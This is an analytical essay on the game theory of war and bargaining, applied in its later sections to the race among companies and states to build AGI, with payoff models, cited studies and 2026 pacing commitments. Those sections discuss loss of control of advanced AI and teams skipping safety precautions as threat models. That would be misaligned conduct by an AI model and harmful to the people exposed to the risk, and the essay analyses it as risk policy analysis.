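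Rivals may fight for years even though most wars don't eliminate the loser. Civil wars since the Second World War have lasted more than seven years on average, according to figures McBride and Skaperdas cite from the economist Paul Collier and colleagues. Like Powell, McBride and Skaperdas doubt that secrets can explain such long wars. They suggest that the chance of a lasting advantage helps prolong them, though we can't infer from a war's length what its leaders hoped to gain.

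They make a similar argument about the First World War. Once the armies had dug trenches, almost everyone could see that neither side would win quickly, yet the governments kept fighting. Tingley cites the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who found that some opposing units cooperated during long periods of contact. A unit that attacked could expect the enemy to strike back the next day. The governments had more to gain from a final victory because they were competing for lasting control of Europe.

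Peace between states is usually armed. McBride and Skaperdas observe that fully disarmed states are hard to find, apart from very small ones such as Andorra and San Marino. In 2007 countries spent an average of about 2.5 per cent of their national income on their armed forces, and very few spent less than 1 per cent. For most states, the practical alternative to war has therefore been an armed peace that they must keep paying for, and the students in McBride and Skaperdas's experiment faced the same choice.

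### Was the resource the cause?

A war may involve land, water or oil without being caused by a shortage of it. The resource may be what each side wants, a source of military power or money to keep fighting, or just something that is where the armies meet.

Competition for cattle may not be the only cause of cattle raids in South Sudan. Lacomba and colleagues describe a 2011 raid in which members of the Murle community killed 600 Lou Nuer, abducted 200 children and stole about 25,000 cows. An estimated 400 Murle also died. Cattle are extremely important to both communities, but the raid was also part of a cycle of revenge that went back decades, so a larger supply of cattle might not have prevented it.

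*Rationalist Experiments on War* checks its laboratory results against Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941. The United States had cut off Japan's oil, and the Japanese navy could not operate for long without it. Japan wanted the oil itself, but it would also grow weaker if it waited, so a historian could reasonably call this a war over a scarce resource or a preventive war.

We cannot distinguish between these explanations by counting the wars in which a resource was present. Suppose 100 border disputes in areas with oil lead to 20 wars, and 100 in areas without oil lead to 10. Oil is then present in two thirds of the wars. But if the disputes were otherwise alike, about 10 of the 20 wars in oil areas would have happened anyway. Oil could explain only the other 10, a third of all the wars.

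Real disputes are rarely so alike. Oil may lie in regions with weak governments, for example, or attract foreign powers that make war more likely for other reasons. Researchers therefore need to compare disputes that were similar before any fighting began, including those that stayed peaceful.

Those peaceful cases are the hardest to find. In the example, 80 of the 100 disputes over oil ended without war, as did 90 of the 100 others. Suppose historians know about every war but only half of the peaceful settlements. They would then overestimate how often both kinds of dispute led to war. They would find 20 wars in 60 disputes over oil, or 33 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent. For the other disputes, they would find 10 wars in 55, or 18 per cent, when the true rate is 10 per cent.

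If governments kept oil deals quieter than other deals, the comparison would be wrong too. Historians who knew about only a quarter of the peaceful oil settlements would find 20 wars in 40 oil disputes, or 50 per cent. Oil would seem to make war almost three times as likely, when in this example it only doubles the risk.

A record of wars can also miss cases in which one side took everything. In Fearon's model of gradual concessions, the weaker state gives up all its land without a fight. Similarly, Germany annexed Austria in 1938 and occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939. Both states lost their independence without a war, so neither loss would appear in a count of how wars end.

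## What can make a compromise hold when one side could take everything?

To protect the weaker side, a compromise has to leave the stronger side with nothing to gain by breaking it later. Austria and Czechoslovakia avoided war with Nazi Germany but still lost their independence. How to arrange such a compromise depends on the obstacle. Arms inspections can help when one side fears a surprise attack, and a lottery can help when two towns have only enough water for one.

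### When half the prize is worthless

If a share of the prize is worth little, the sides can draw lots for all of it, take turns holding it, have the winner pay the loser, or trade concessions on another issue. Fearon notes that the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. In 238 BC, Carthage avoided a war with Rome by giving up Sardinia and paying 1,200 talents.

The Mafia's lotteries for construction contracts probably worked partly because there would always be another contract. Suppose a contract worth 100 comes up every period, and two families can each spend 20 to fight for it with even odds. A fight is then worth 30 to each family on average. If they draw lots instead, the loser gets nothing now but averages 50 from each later draw. If one fight would lead to fights over every later contract, the loser should accept the draw when its discount factor (the value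 it places on a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now) is at least 0.6. Taking turns lowers the threshold to about 0.43, because the family that stands aside is certain to get the next contract. Neither method works if there is only one contract, or if the loser would go bankrupt before the next.

Payments and trades can fail for political reasons. Princes often bought, sold and divided land before the age of nationalism, but Fearon argues that the reaction at home made this harder for later leaders. Some people also refuse any substitute for what they are fighting over. Baliga and Sjöström cite the argument that each side in a dispute over a sacred place will accept only complete victory, and they add that pride or ideology can also rule out settling a dispute by coin toss.

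A payment can also make the threat worse. Baliga and Sjöström call this "Ethelred's trap", after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders. Suppose a raider has a 40 per cent chance of winning a kingdom worth 100, and attacking costs 10. A payment of 30 is enough to keep it away. If it spends the money on ships and its chance rises to 60 per cent, keeping it away next year will cost 50. Paying in goods that are hard to turn into weapons is safer.

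### When striking first pays

Better defences reduce the temptation to attack first. In the $100 contest, where a fight costs each player $20, the safe divisions depend on how often a surprise attack succeeds:

| Attacker's chance of winning | Each player needs at least | Safe shares for each player |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $60 | None |
| 65% | $45 | $45 to $55 |
| 50% | $30 | $30 to $70 |
| 40% | $20 | $20 to $80 |

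Forces that can survive an attack and hit back also help, by raising the attacker's costs. If a surprise attack still wins 80 per cent of the time but retaliation costs the attacker another $15, each player again needs only $45. Retaliation deters an attack only if the attacker expects it. A shield that protected one side from retaliation would make compromise harder to sustain, because that side could strike first at less cost.

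Rivals can also move their armies apart. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011), a study of how states negotiate over their own military strength, gives the example of India and Pakistan, which eased a crisis in 2002 by withdrawing troops from their border. But troops can return, and an order to keep them back can be reversed. On 30 July 1914 the French prime minister ordered his army to stay ten kilometres from the German border, and General Joffre later reversed the order. A withdrawal gives more protection if the troops would take a long time to return and the other side could see them coming.

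### When one side is about to grow stronger

Chadefaux asks why a rising state wouldn't avoid a preventive war by giving up some of its future strength. In his model, two states bargain over territory in two periods. They also bargain over military resources, which have no value in themselves but determine each side's chance of winning in the next period. If the rising state hands over enough of these now, it will be too weak to demand much later, so its rival has no reason to attack. Chadefaux proves that war never occurs in this model, however large or rapid the shift in power would have been.

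States have made bargains of this kind. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul kept his navy at two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. After the First World War, the United States was building a fleet that would soon have overtaken the British one. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the navies of five powers and led to the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. It did not last, because Japan, one of the five, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

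A rising state can instead let its rival grow too. When Russia's victories over Turkey alarmed Austria after 1769, Russia, Austria and Prussia restored the balance by each taking land from Poland. This kept the peace among the three of them.

Chadefaux also explains why such bargains may fail:

- **Some strengths are hard to hand over.** A state can't give away its experience or morale, though Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because these are of little use without soldiers and weapons.
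- **Power can jump.** A state may find no halfway point between having no nuclear weapon and having one, so any concession is either too small to reassure its rival or so large that it leaves the state itself in danger.
- **Growth may be worth more than peace.** China might refuse to slow its economy just to reassure its neighbours. In the earlier example of a preventive war, A would have to give up about four fifths of its gain in power to prevent an attack.
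- **The rising side may be impatient.** It may then refuse to give up anything now for the sake of peace later, even if its rival is patient enough to fight over the future.
- **There may be other rivals.** A state that disarms to reassure one neighbour may tempt another.

Transferring the prize in stages avoids some of these problems, because each transfer changes the balance only slightly. But in Fearon's model of gradual concessions, staging protects the weaker side only if its chance of winning falls slowly as it gives up land.

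Chadefaux suspects that bargains over power are more common than the historical record shows, because many states hold back without a treaty when they expect a rival to object. This is plausible but hard to test, because a state that limits its army to avoid a war may look just like one that never wanted a larger army.

### When neither side knows what the other wants

Two sides that want peace may still fight if neither can be sure that the other wants it too. A side can offer evidence that it wants peace by giving up something that only an attacker would need. In the $100 contest, moving troops back might reduce a surprise attack's chance of success from 80 to 65 per cent. A player who plans to attack would lose $15 on average by doing this, while a peaceful player would lose almost nothing. In 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced a cut of 500,000 troops, which according to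 Chadefaux made a surprise attack in Europe almost impossible.

Inspectors can confirm that troops have left, but they can't measure a government's willingness to fight. A state may also refuse inspection because it would expose its plans or weaknesses. Japan had the same reason to hide its strength from Russia in 1904.

A mediator may help if both sides know each other's chances of winning but not how much a war would cost the other. Baliga and Sjöström explain that the mediator can propose dividing the prize in proportion to those chances. In an even contest for $100, each side would get $50. War would give each side an average of $50 minus its own costs, so both would accept the proposal, whatever those costs were.

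But a side that can make the first demand may prefer to risk a war for a larger share, as A did earlier when it did not know how much a war would hurt B. Mediation therefore has to come before either side can seize what it wants.

A compromise may also fail if the sides hide their strength. Suppose two sides are contesting $100, and each has either a strong army or a weak one, with equal probability. Only that side knows which. A strong army beats a weak one 90 per cent of the time, and equal armies have even odds, so a side with a strong army has a 70 per cent chance of winning on average. If war costs it $10, it will refuse any fixed share below $60. When both armies are strong, the two sides need at least $120 between them, so no division of the $100 can satisfy both. Offering more to any side that claimed to be strong wouldn't help, because a weak side would make the same claim.

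Governments may also avoid clear signals on purpose. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, wanted to hide how strongly Germany supported Austria, so he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war. He also pretended to go along with British proposals for a conference. Fearon suggests this may be why Britain's foreign secretary didn't see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time it had become harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

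### When nobody can enforce the bargain

A third party can protect an agreement by punishing whoever breaks it, and the punishment can be smaller than the prize. When attacking brings $60 and sharing brings $50, a penalty above $10 is enough if it is certain to be imposed. In the example of the two towns drawing lots for water, the loser could expect 30 from attacking, so a guarantor would have to add a penalty of at least 30.

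The guarantor must still be willing to act if one side breaks the compromise, and strong enough to punish that side when it has just gained the whole prize. It must also be trustworthy, since a power that can force both sides to obey may be able to take the prize for itself.

Joint ownership relies less on punishment. In 1951 France, West Germany and four other countries put their coal and steel industries under a common High Authority, which could monitor production and fine members that broke the rules. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister who had proposed the idea, said the plan would make war "not only unthinkable but materially impossible". The High Authority could not have stopped a determined government by force. But as Chadefaux points out, its monitoring would have given early warning of rearmament, and the arrangement let Germany's economy grow, unlike the peace terms after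 the First World War.

France and Germany have not fought since, but they also had other reasons for peace, including trade and a common fear of the Soviet Union. Joint ownership also works only while neither partner can seize the shared property and run it alone. (If one country had owned all the steelworks, it could have kept them.)

### Would a much larger prize remove the reason to fight?

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler suggests that the enormous growth he thinks AI could make possible might remove the reason to fight over scarce resources. He accepts that dividing a fixed total is a zero-sum game. But if the total grew a thousandfold, he argues, securing a substantial share would matter far more than getting 90 per cent instead of 50, and trying to take more would risk a destructive conflict for little benefit.

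Whether this is true depends on how much people value each extra unit. Suppose first that x units are worth x/(x + 10), which rises quickly and then levels off just below 1. Alternatively, suppose they are worth the square root of x, which keeps rising. The last column shows how likely a side would have to be to win before it gambled half the total for all of it, if fighting cost nothing:

| Value of x units | Total | Value of half | Value of all | Chance of winning needed |
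|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/(x + 10) | 20 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 75% |
| x/(x + 10) | 2,000 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 99.5% |
| Square root of x | 20 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 71% |
| Square root of x | 2,000 | 31.6 | 44.7 | 71% |

With the first formula, taking all of 20 instead of half adds 0.17, while taking all of 2,000 instead of half adds only 0.005, so growth almost removes the reason to fight. With the square root, taking everything is always worth 41 per cent more than taking half, so growth does not change the gamble.

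If each extra unit of a resource is worth as much as the last, growth in the resource can make compromise harder, because the losses from war become small relative to the prize. If each side would lose 20 by fighting, the bargaining range covers 40 per cent of a prize of 100 but only 0.4 per cent of a prize of 10,000.

Drexler measures value on a logarithmic scale, so doubling a small fortune adds as much value as doubling a large one. Getting 90 per cent of the total instead of 50 therefore adds the same value however large the total is. So his argument depends on how that gain compares with what each side has to lose.

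For example, suppose two sides each hold half of the present total and expect it to grow. Each can share the larger total equally or try to take 90 per cent of it, and a side that tries and fails keeps only what it has now. If the total will grow by half, trying is worthwhile when the chance of success is at least 41 per cent. If it will grow a thousandfold, the chance must be at least 92 per cent.

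This works only if the sides make one decision about all the growth, as Drexler acknowledges in a footnote. A thousandfold increase is roughly the same as 17 successive increases of 50 per cent. If the sides faced a new choice before each increase, a 41 per cent chance of success would be enough to tempt them every time.

Some evidence suggests that many people's wants are limited. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their ideal life. The share who chose the largest prize on offer, $100 billion, ranged from 8 to 39 per cent across countries. But the question was about personal wealth, and nobody had to give up anything to a rival. One side with unlimited wants may also be enough to cause a conflict.

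Abundance helps least when people want to have more than others. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (2015) models a small population in which the most successful strategies spread. In such a population, a player can benefit from a fight that leaves it worse off if its rival loses more. If two equally strong players contest a resource worth 100, a player in a very large population should accept any peaceful share of at least 25. In a population of four, it should hold out for at least 33. With only two players, each should refuse anything below 50, so both will accept only an equal split.

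These thresholds are percentages of the prize, so a larger prize would not change them. In an experiment cited in the article, stronger players often rejected an equal split, even though fighting lowered their own earnings.

Growth doesn't necessarily make anyone safer either. If the odds of winning depend on the ratio of the two sides' arms, multiplying both by ten leaves the odds unchanged. If they depend on the difference, as in the logistic formula, growth can make the stronger side much more likely to win. When k is 0.02, a side with 60 units of arms has a 60 per cent chance of beating a rival with 40. With 600 against 400, its chance is 98 per cent.

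Drexler accepts that the desire for power over others remains a problem. He also says that good defences could keep a poorer side safe from a richer one, but he leaves the argument for elsewhere. If he is right, those defences would have to be in place before abundance could bring peace.

### Two ways to misjudge a conflict

A side that treats a divisible prize as winner-take-all may start an avoidable fight, but one that offers restraint to a rival able and willing to win outright may be defeated. In the $100 contest with surprise attacks, when a fight costs each player $40, a player loses $10 by attacking a peaceful rival and $30 by holding back against an attacker, so even a 25 per cent risk of attack was enough to end restraint. Attacking a peaceful rival also costs that rival $70, which the attacker has no selfish reason to count. If both sides consider only their own losses, they will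 fight more often than is good for them together.

Russia made something like the first mistake when it refused Japan's offers of compromise before the war of 1904. The tsar and his advisers did not want that war, which they saw as an expensive distraction from Europe.

Britain's concessions to Germany in the 1930s, which Powell discusses, are an example of the second. After Germany annexed Austria, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, thought Germany might be starting to expand eastward but did not want to "rush to conclusions". A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's ambitions in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

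Anyone trying to work out which mistake is more likely can ask these questions in order:

1. **Is there any division, lottery or payment that both sides would prefer to fighting?** If so, treating the conflict as winner-take-all is a mistake, though an agreement may still need protection. If the rival would refuse everything short of total victory, offering restraint is the greater danger.
2. **Would either side gain by breaking the agreement?** If neither would, fear is the main danger, and an avoidable fight is the likelier mistake.
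3. **Could the victim of a broken agreement recover and respond?** If so, a side can risk some trust and retaliate if necessary. If defeat would be final, it needs protection before it holds back.
4. **Will the balance of power change soon, or would the agreement itself change it?** If the rival is about to become much stronger, it may not keep terms that suit it today.
5. **Could each side detect cheating in time, and could anyone stop it?** If not, restraint is much riskier, even when both sides would benefit from it.

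When a side doesn't know whether its rival can be satisfied, it can test the rival with a concession that doesn't weaken its own position. Trade or money may work, as long as the rival can't easily turn them into weapons. Giving up land with strategic value is much more dangerous. Britain and France learned more about Hitler's aims after they let him take the Sudetenland, but by then Czechoslovakia had lost its border fortifications.

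## Is the race to build advanced AI winner-take-all, a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

Several companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most or all of the mental work that people now do. Superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability at nearly all of that work, may follow. Advocates of the race argue that whoever succeeds first will gain a decisive advantage. On this view, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma, because nobody can risk slowing down even if slowing down together would make everyone safer.

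But the fact that companies are racing doesn't show that racing is in their interest. Rivals would also race in a deadlock, in a stag hunt where they distrusted each other, or if they had simply misjudged the risks.

### If someone is sure to build it

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), describes two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk. One country will develop AGI first and get A. The other will adopt the technology later and get a smaller amount, B.

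If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either country accelerates, both bear an expected harm c from misuse of the technology, loss of control over it and war between great powers.

Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.2. The payoffs are then:

- T = 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 − c = 84 − c, for accelerating alone
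- R = 60, if neither accelerates
- P = 60 − c, if both accelerate
- S = 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20 − c = 36 − c, for staying slow while the other accelerates

| Shared cost c | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74 | 60 | 50 | 26 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 40 | 44 | 60 | 20 | −4 | Stag hunt |

The boundary is at c = 24. By accelerating alone, a country raises its chance of being first from 50 to 80 per cent, and being first is worth 80 more than being second, so it gains 0.3 × 80 = 24. In general the race is a prisoner's dilemma if

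(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a stag hunt if c is larger. Anything that narrows the gap between first and second place makes restraint easier. If the second country could expect 60 instead of 20, the boundary would fall to 12.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that if the US and Chinese governments both believe the benefits of being first outweigh the risks of haste, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. But they don't estimate A, B or c, so despite their report's title, they don't establish which game the two countries are playing.

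The model's assumptions also rule out some games. Two countries that both accelerate have the same odds as two that don't, but each also loses c. Both must therefore prefer mutual restraint, which makes Deadlock impossible.

Chicken is possible only under conditions that Abraham and colleagues consider unrealistic, but this is partly because they assume the same cost, c, whether one country accelerates or both do. They acknowledge that a different assumption would change the game. If c were 10 when one country accelerated and 40 when both did, the payoffs would be T = 74, R = 60, S = 26 and P = 20, which is their order in chicken.

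### If both sides could stop

Now suppose that neither side has to build the technology at all. If both stop, nothing changes, and each gets 0. If one side builds it alone, that side is sure to be first, and if both build it, each has an even chance. Whoever is first, there is a probability q that the technology causes a catastrophe that costs each side D. Otherwise the winner gets W and the loser gets L, which may be negative. So:

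- T = (1 − q)W − qD, for building alone
- R = 0, if both stop
- P = (1 − q)(W + L)/2 − qD, if both build
- S = (1 − q)L − qD, for stopping while the other builds

A side has no reason to break an agreement to stop if T is below zero, which is true when q is greater than

W / (W + D)

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the boundary is 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the boundary is 1 per cent, and if the two are equal it is 50 per cent. With W at 100, L at −60 and D at 900, the game changes twice as the risk rises:

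| Risk of catastrophe q | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 0 | 10.8 | −68.4 | Deadlock |
| 5% | 50 | 0 | −26 | −102 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | −100 | 0 | −164 | −228 | Stag hunt |

Deadlock appears at low risk because the winner gains more than the loser loses. An even chance of gaining 100 or losing 60 is worth 20 on average, so both sides would rather race than stop unless the risk of catastrophe is above about 2.2 per cent. If the loser lost 100 instead of 60, a fair race would be worth nothing on average and the deadlock would disappear.

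Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt doesn't depend on L, how bad it would be to lose. It depends on whether a side would keep racing if its rival had stopped, and in that case the side can't lose by stopping too. A larger L can still make each side far more nervous about trusting the other.

### Why the two boundaries differ

In both models, a side weighs what it would gain by racing while its rival holds back against the extra risk it would create. If the gain is larger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma (or possibly a deadlock, in the model with a pause), and if the risk is larger, it is a stag hunt.

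The models differ in whether restraint can prevent AGI from being built. In the RAND model, someone will build it anyway, so a country that breaks the agreement only improves its chance of winning the prize. If both sides can stop, a country that breaks the agreement gains the whole prize, because otherwise nobody would have it.

They also count different risks. The RAND cost c covers only the danger added by haste, while q covers the total danger of building the technology. If a catastrophe is a loss of 900, as above, the RAND boundary of 24 means haste adds about 2.7 percentage points to the risk, which is consistent with a boundary of 10 per cent for the total risk. A government might reasonably see one proposal as a stag hunt and the other as a prisoner's dilemma.

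The largest disagreements are about the probabilities and payoffs. Nobody has measured the risk of a catastrophe from a technology that doesn't exist yet, and people who agree about the risk may still value winning differently. The payoffs also depend on who is deciding. A company may get most of the benefit of being first, while people everywhere would share the harm, so a company that counted only its own losses would race at a level of risk that the public would reject.

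### When the finish line is close

Abraham and colleagues extend their model so that the countries choose a pace in every round until AGI arrives and the game ends. Until then, both also earn something from ordinary progress in AI. The probability p that AGI does not arrive in a given round has much the same effect as the discount factor in the repeated contests.

Take the case where c is 10, which is a prisoner's dilemma in a single round. Suppose each country earns 5 per round while both keep to the baseline pace, 3 while both accelerate, and 6 in a round when it accelerates alone. If either accelerates, both do so from then on. The value of each choice depends on how soon AGI is likely to arrive:

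| Chance that AGI arrives each round | Keep to the baseline pace | Accelerate first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 105 | 82.1 |
| 50% | 65 | 66.5 |
| 90% | 60.6 | 72.2 |

A distant finish protects the agreement and a close one destroys it.

Earnings during the race can also work against restraint. If each country had to keep to its first choice, accelerating alone earned 2 more per round than the baseline pace, and the chance of arrival was 10 per cent, mutual restraint would be stable only if the shared cost exceeded 42, instead of 24. Companies that sell each new model as they develop it may be closer to this position.

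*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) reaches a similar result by a different method. In its model, teams copy the strategies that earn the most. Some teams always follow safety precautions, some never do and move s times as fast, and some start safely and then copy their rival's last move. A team that ignores safety has a probability r of a disaster in which it loses its winnings.

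When the prize is near and reckless teams are s times as fast as careful ones, the teams are better off all being careful if the risk, r, is above 1 − 1/s. But carefulness spreads only if r is above 1 − 1/(3s). If reckless teams are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, reckless teams take over even though everyone would gain from safety, because a reckless team that meets a careful one wins the whole prize. In one simulation with a risk of 75 per cent, the reckless strategy made up 81 per cent of the population.

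When the prize is near, copying a reckless rival doesn't help, because a team that was careful for even one round has already fallen behind. When the prize is distant, copying helps keep teams safe, even if they often fail to catch each other cutting corners. Han and colleagues suggest that announcing that AGI is near may speed up the race. The problem gets worse with more teams, because it is more likely that at least one is reckless.

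These thresholds are much higher than 10 per cent because a team in this model loses only what it would have won if a disaster happens. They also leave out harm to the careful teams and to everyone else.

In an older model, published in 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied how the teams' abilities, hostility to each other and uncertainty affect how carefully they work. Abraham and colleagues call the model foundational but point out that it leaves out the teams' reasons for investing in the race.

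### How much trust would restraint need?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They accept the racers' assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this, but argue that these same assumptions make the race so dangerous.

A government that expects to be at its rival's mercy has a reason to attack preventively, perhaps by destroying data centres. A system that could defeat a superpower's army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of it would have more power than a democracy could check. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each side would prefer to hold back if it believed the other would.

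*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race, as it can in a stag hunt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

A stag hunt can still end in a race. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States believes there is a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. The United States would hold back if an agreement with China could reduce the 20 per cent to less than 10.

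How much a country needs to trust its rival depends heavily on the payoffs. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, a country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. It should then hold back unless the chance that its rival is racing is at least 89 per cent. This supports their claim that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

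But the model with a pause leaves much less room for distrust. With a 12 per cent risk of catastrophe, the race is only just a stag hunt, and a side should start building if it sees more than a 22 per cent chance that its rival is secretly doing so. If the harm from losing the race were 500 instead of 60, that limit would fall to 7 per cent. At a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, the limit would be 61 per cent if the harm were 60 and 29 per cent if it were 500. Advocates of racing are therefore right that the fear of losing matters, but it is a reason to improve inspections rather than give up on an agreement.

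### Does the first developer win everything?

Most of these arguments assume that being first brings a large and lasting lead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this assumption explicit by including the second developer's share of the market, which it predicts will be close to zero. The larger that share, the safer the technology has to be before rushing is worthwhile. Suppose again that the prize is 100 and a catastrophe costs 900, and ignore the cost of investment. A leader that takes the whole market gains by deploying AGI if the risk of catastrophe is below 10 per cent. If the second developer would get half the market, the risk would have to be below 5.3 per cent.

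Current leads in the race are short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, as saying that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei argues for a slower race in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

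ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind the US, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow so closely. Chinese companies learn from American models after their release, copy techniques that have already worked and avoid paying for experiments that failed.

Both figures are rough, since the first comes from Amodei, who runs one of the competitors, and the second is one analyst's estimate. But on either figure, being first with a new model hasn't yet removed any serious rival. A company may earn a great deal from a few months' lead and then have to compete for the lead again.

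A later lead could still be decisive. If AI took over AI research and made the leader's work ten times as fast, a six-month lead would be worth five years of work at the earlier pace. According to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

Even that might not bring victory. Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for a decisive military advantage. Military power would have to jump suddenly, because rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement. The new system would also have to stop a nuclear power from retaliating, which a better chatbot or a faster research laboratory doesn't do by itself. We can't tell from current models whether a future system would meet either condition. Governments may have to decide whether to hold back before anyone knows, and if they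 are confident that the first developer will win everything, they may race even if they are wrong.

### Can a leader slow down alone?

A country that is six months ahead can slow down somewhat without losing its lead, whereas in the symmetric models either side becomes the likely loser as soon as it slows down.

ChinaTalk considers two ways for the United States to use its lead. Limiting the computing power that American companies use, or their use of AI to automate research, would probably shrink that lead but not eliminate it. Waiting longer to release finished models might shrink it even less. If Chinese companies gain six months by closely following American ones, and American companies delay every release by six months, the Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the true gap may hardly change.

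This second method doesn't slow the growth of AI capabilities inside the companies, so it gives little protection against losing control of a system before its release. The conclusion also depends on how much of China's progress comes from following.

Lifland (2026), a member of the AI Futures Project, objects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the available time is far too short. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. If so, a lead of several months is not enough, and the United States would need an agreement with China. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how long it takes to make advanced AI safe rather than how far behind China is.

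### What companies and governments did in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement employees signed in July, describes the problem in almost the same terms as the models. It says each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone, and it asks the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing the automation of AI research.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four largest AI companies endorsed slower development within a nine-hour period on 12 September. In an essay that autumn, Amodei had proposed independent evaluators inside companies, cooperation between democratic governments and industry on the pace of development, and coordination with China on safety while keeping export controls. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

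In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei went further and proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI may take over its own improvement, and control the pace of frontier development. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he regards law as the only way to ensure that most companies comply. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though smaller experiments continued.

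The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also defended competition as a source of progress and protection against concentrated power, so OpenAI wasn't proposing to end the race.

The White House took a narrower approach. It had already agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and several companies had signed its voluntary accord on superintelligence. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* describes a meeting on 3 December between officials and SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. Neither commitment limits how fast a company may develop new models.

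Anthropic's six-week delay is weak evidence against a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player shouldn't hold back alone. The delay was shorter than the lead a company might have, and Anthropic used the time to protect its own model from theft, which was in its own interest. Amodei also argues that safe practices attract talented staff, which pushes other companies to copy them. This "Race to the Top" would offset at least part of what a company loses by holding back. However, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that a company that stays in the lead to set an example also encourages the others to speed up.

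Restraint can reassure a rival only if the rival can see it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. The company mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the author accepts that the schedule changed. But a rival would still have to take Anthropic's word for when training starts again.

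Embedded evaluators could provide better evidence if companies gave them enough access. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, companies have not given them the same access as employees because they also need to protect trade secrets. Katzke and Futerman, drawing on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, describe the same trade-off between openness and security in arms control.

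The calls for pacing also leave open whether everyone wants the same kind of restraint. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that AI will bring great benefits and that it can be safe. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* asks whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included every relevant party. The answer would help distinguish a deadlock from the other games. Such a pause would remove his first reason for refusing, but the other two would remain.

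Two sides can be in a deadlock over a pause and still gain from a slower race. In the earlier example, with a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, a mutual race was worth 10.8 to each side and a mutual pause was worth nothing. If both could halve the risk by slowing down, with the odds of winning still even, each would get 15.4. But a side that raced against a slower rival would have an 80 per cent chance of winning and would get about 58, so the choice between racing and slowing down would be a prisoner's dilemma.

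Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. This plan treats the race as a possible stag hunt but doesn't depend on its being one. It works only if the United States can tell, before its lead runs out, whether China would prefer a mutual slowdown to racing.

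## Can rivals share compute, or does control of it settle the contest?

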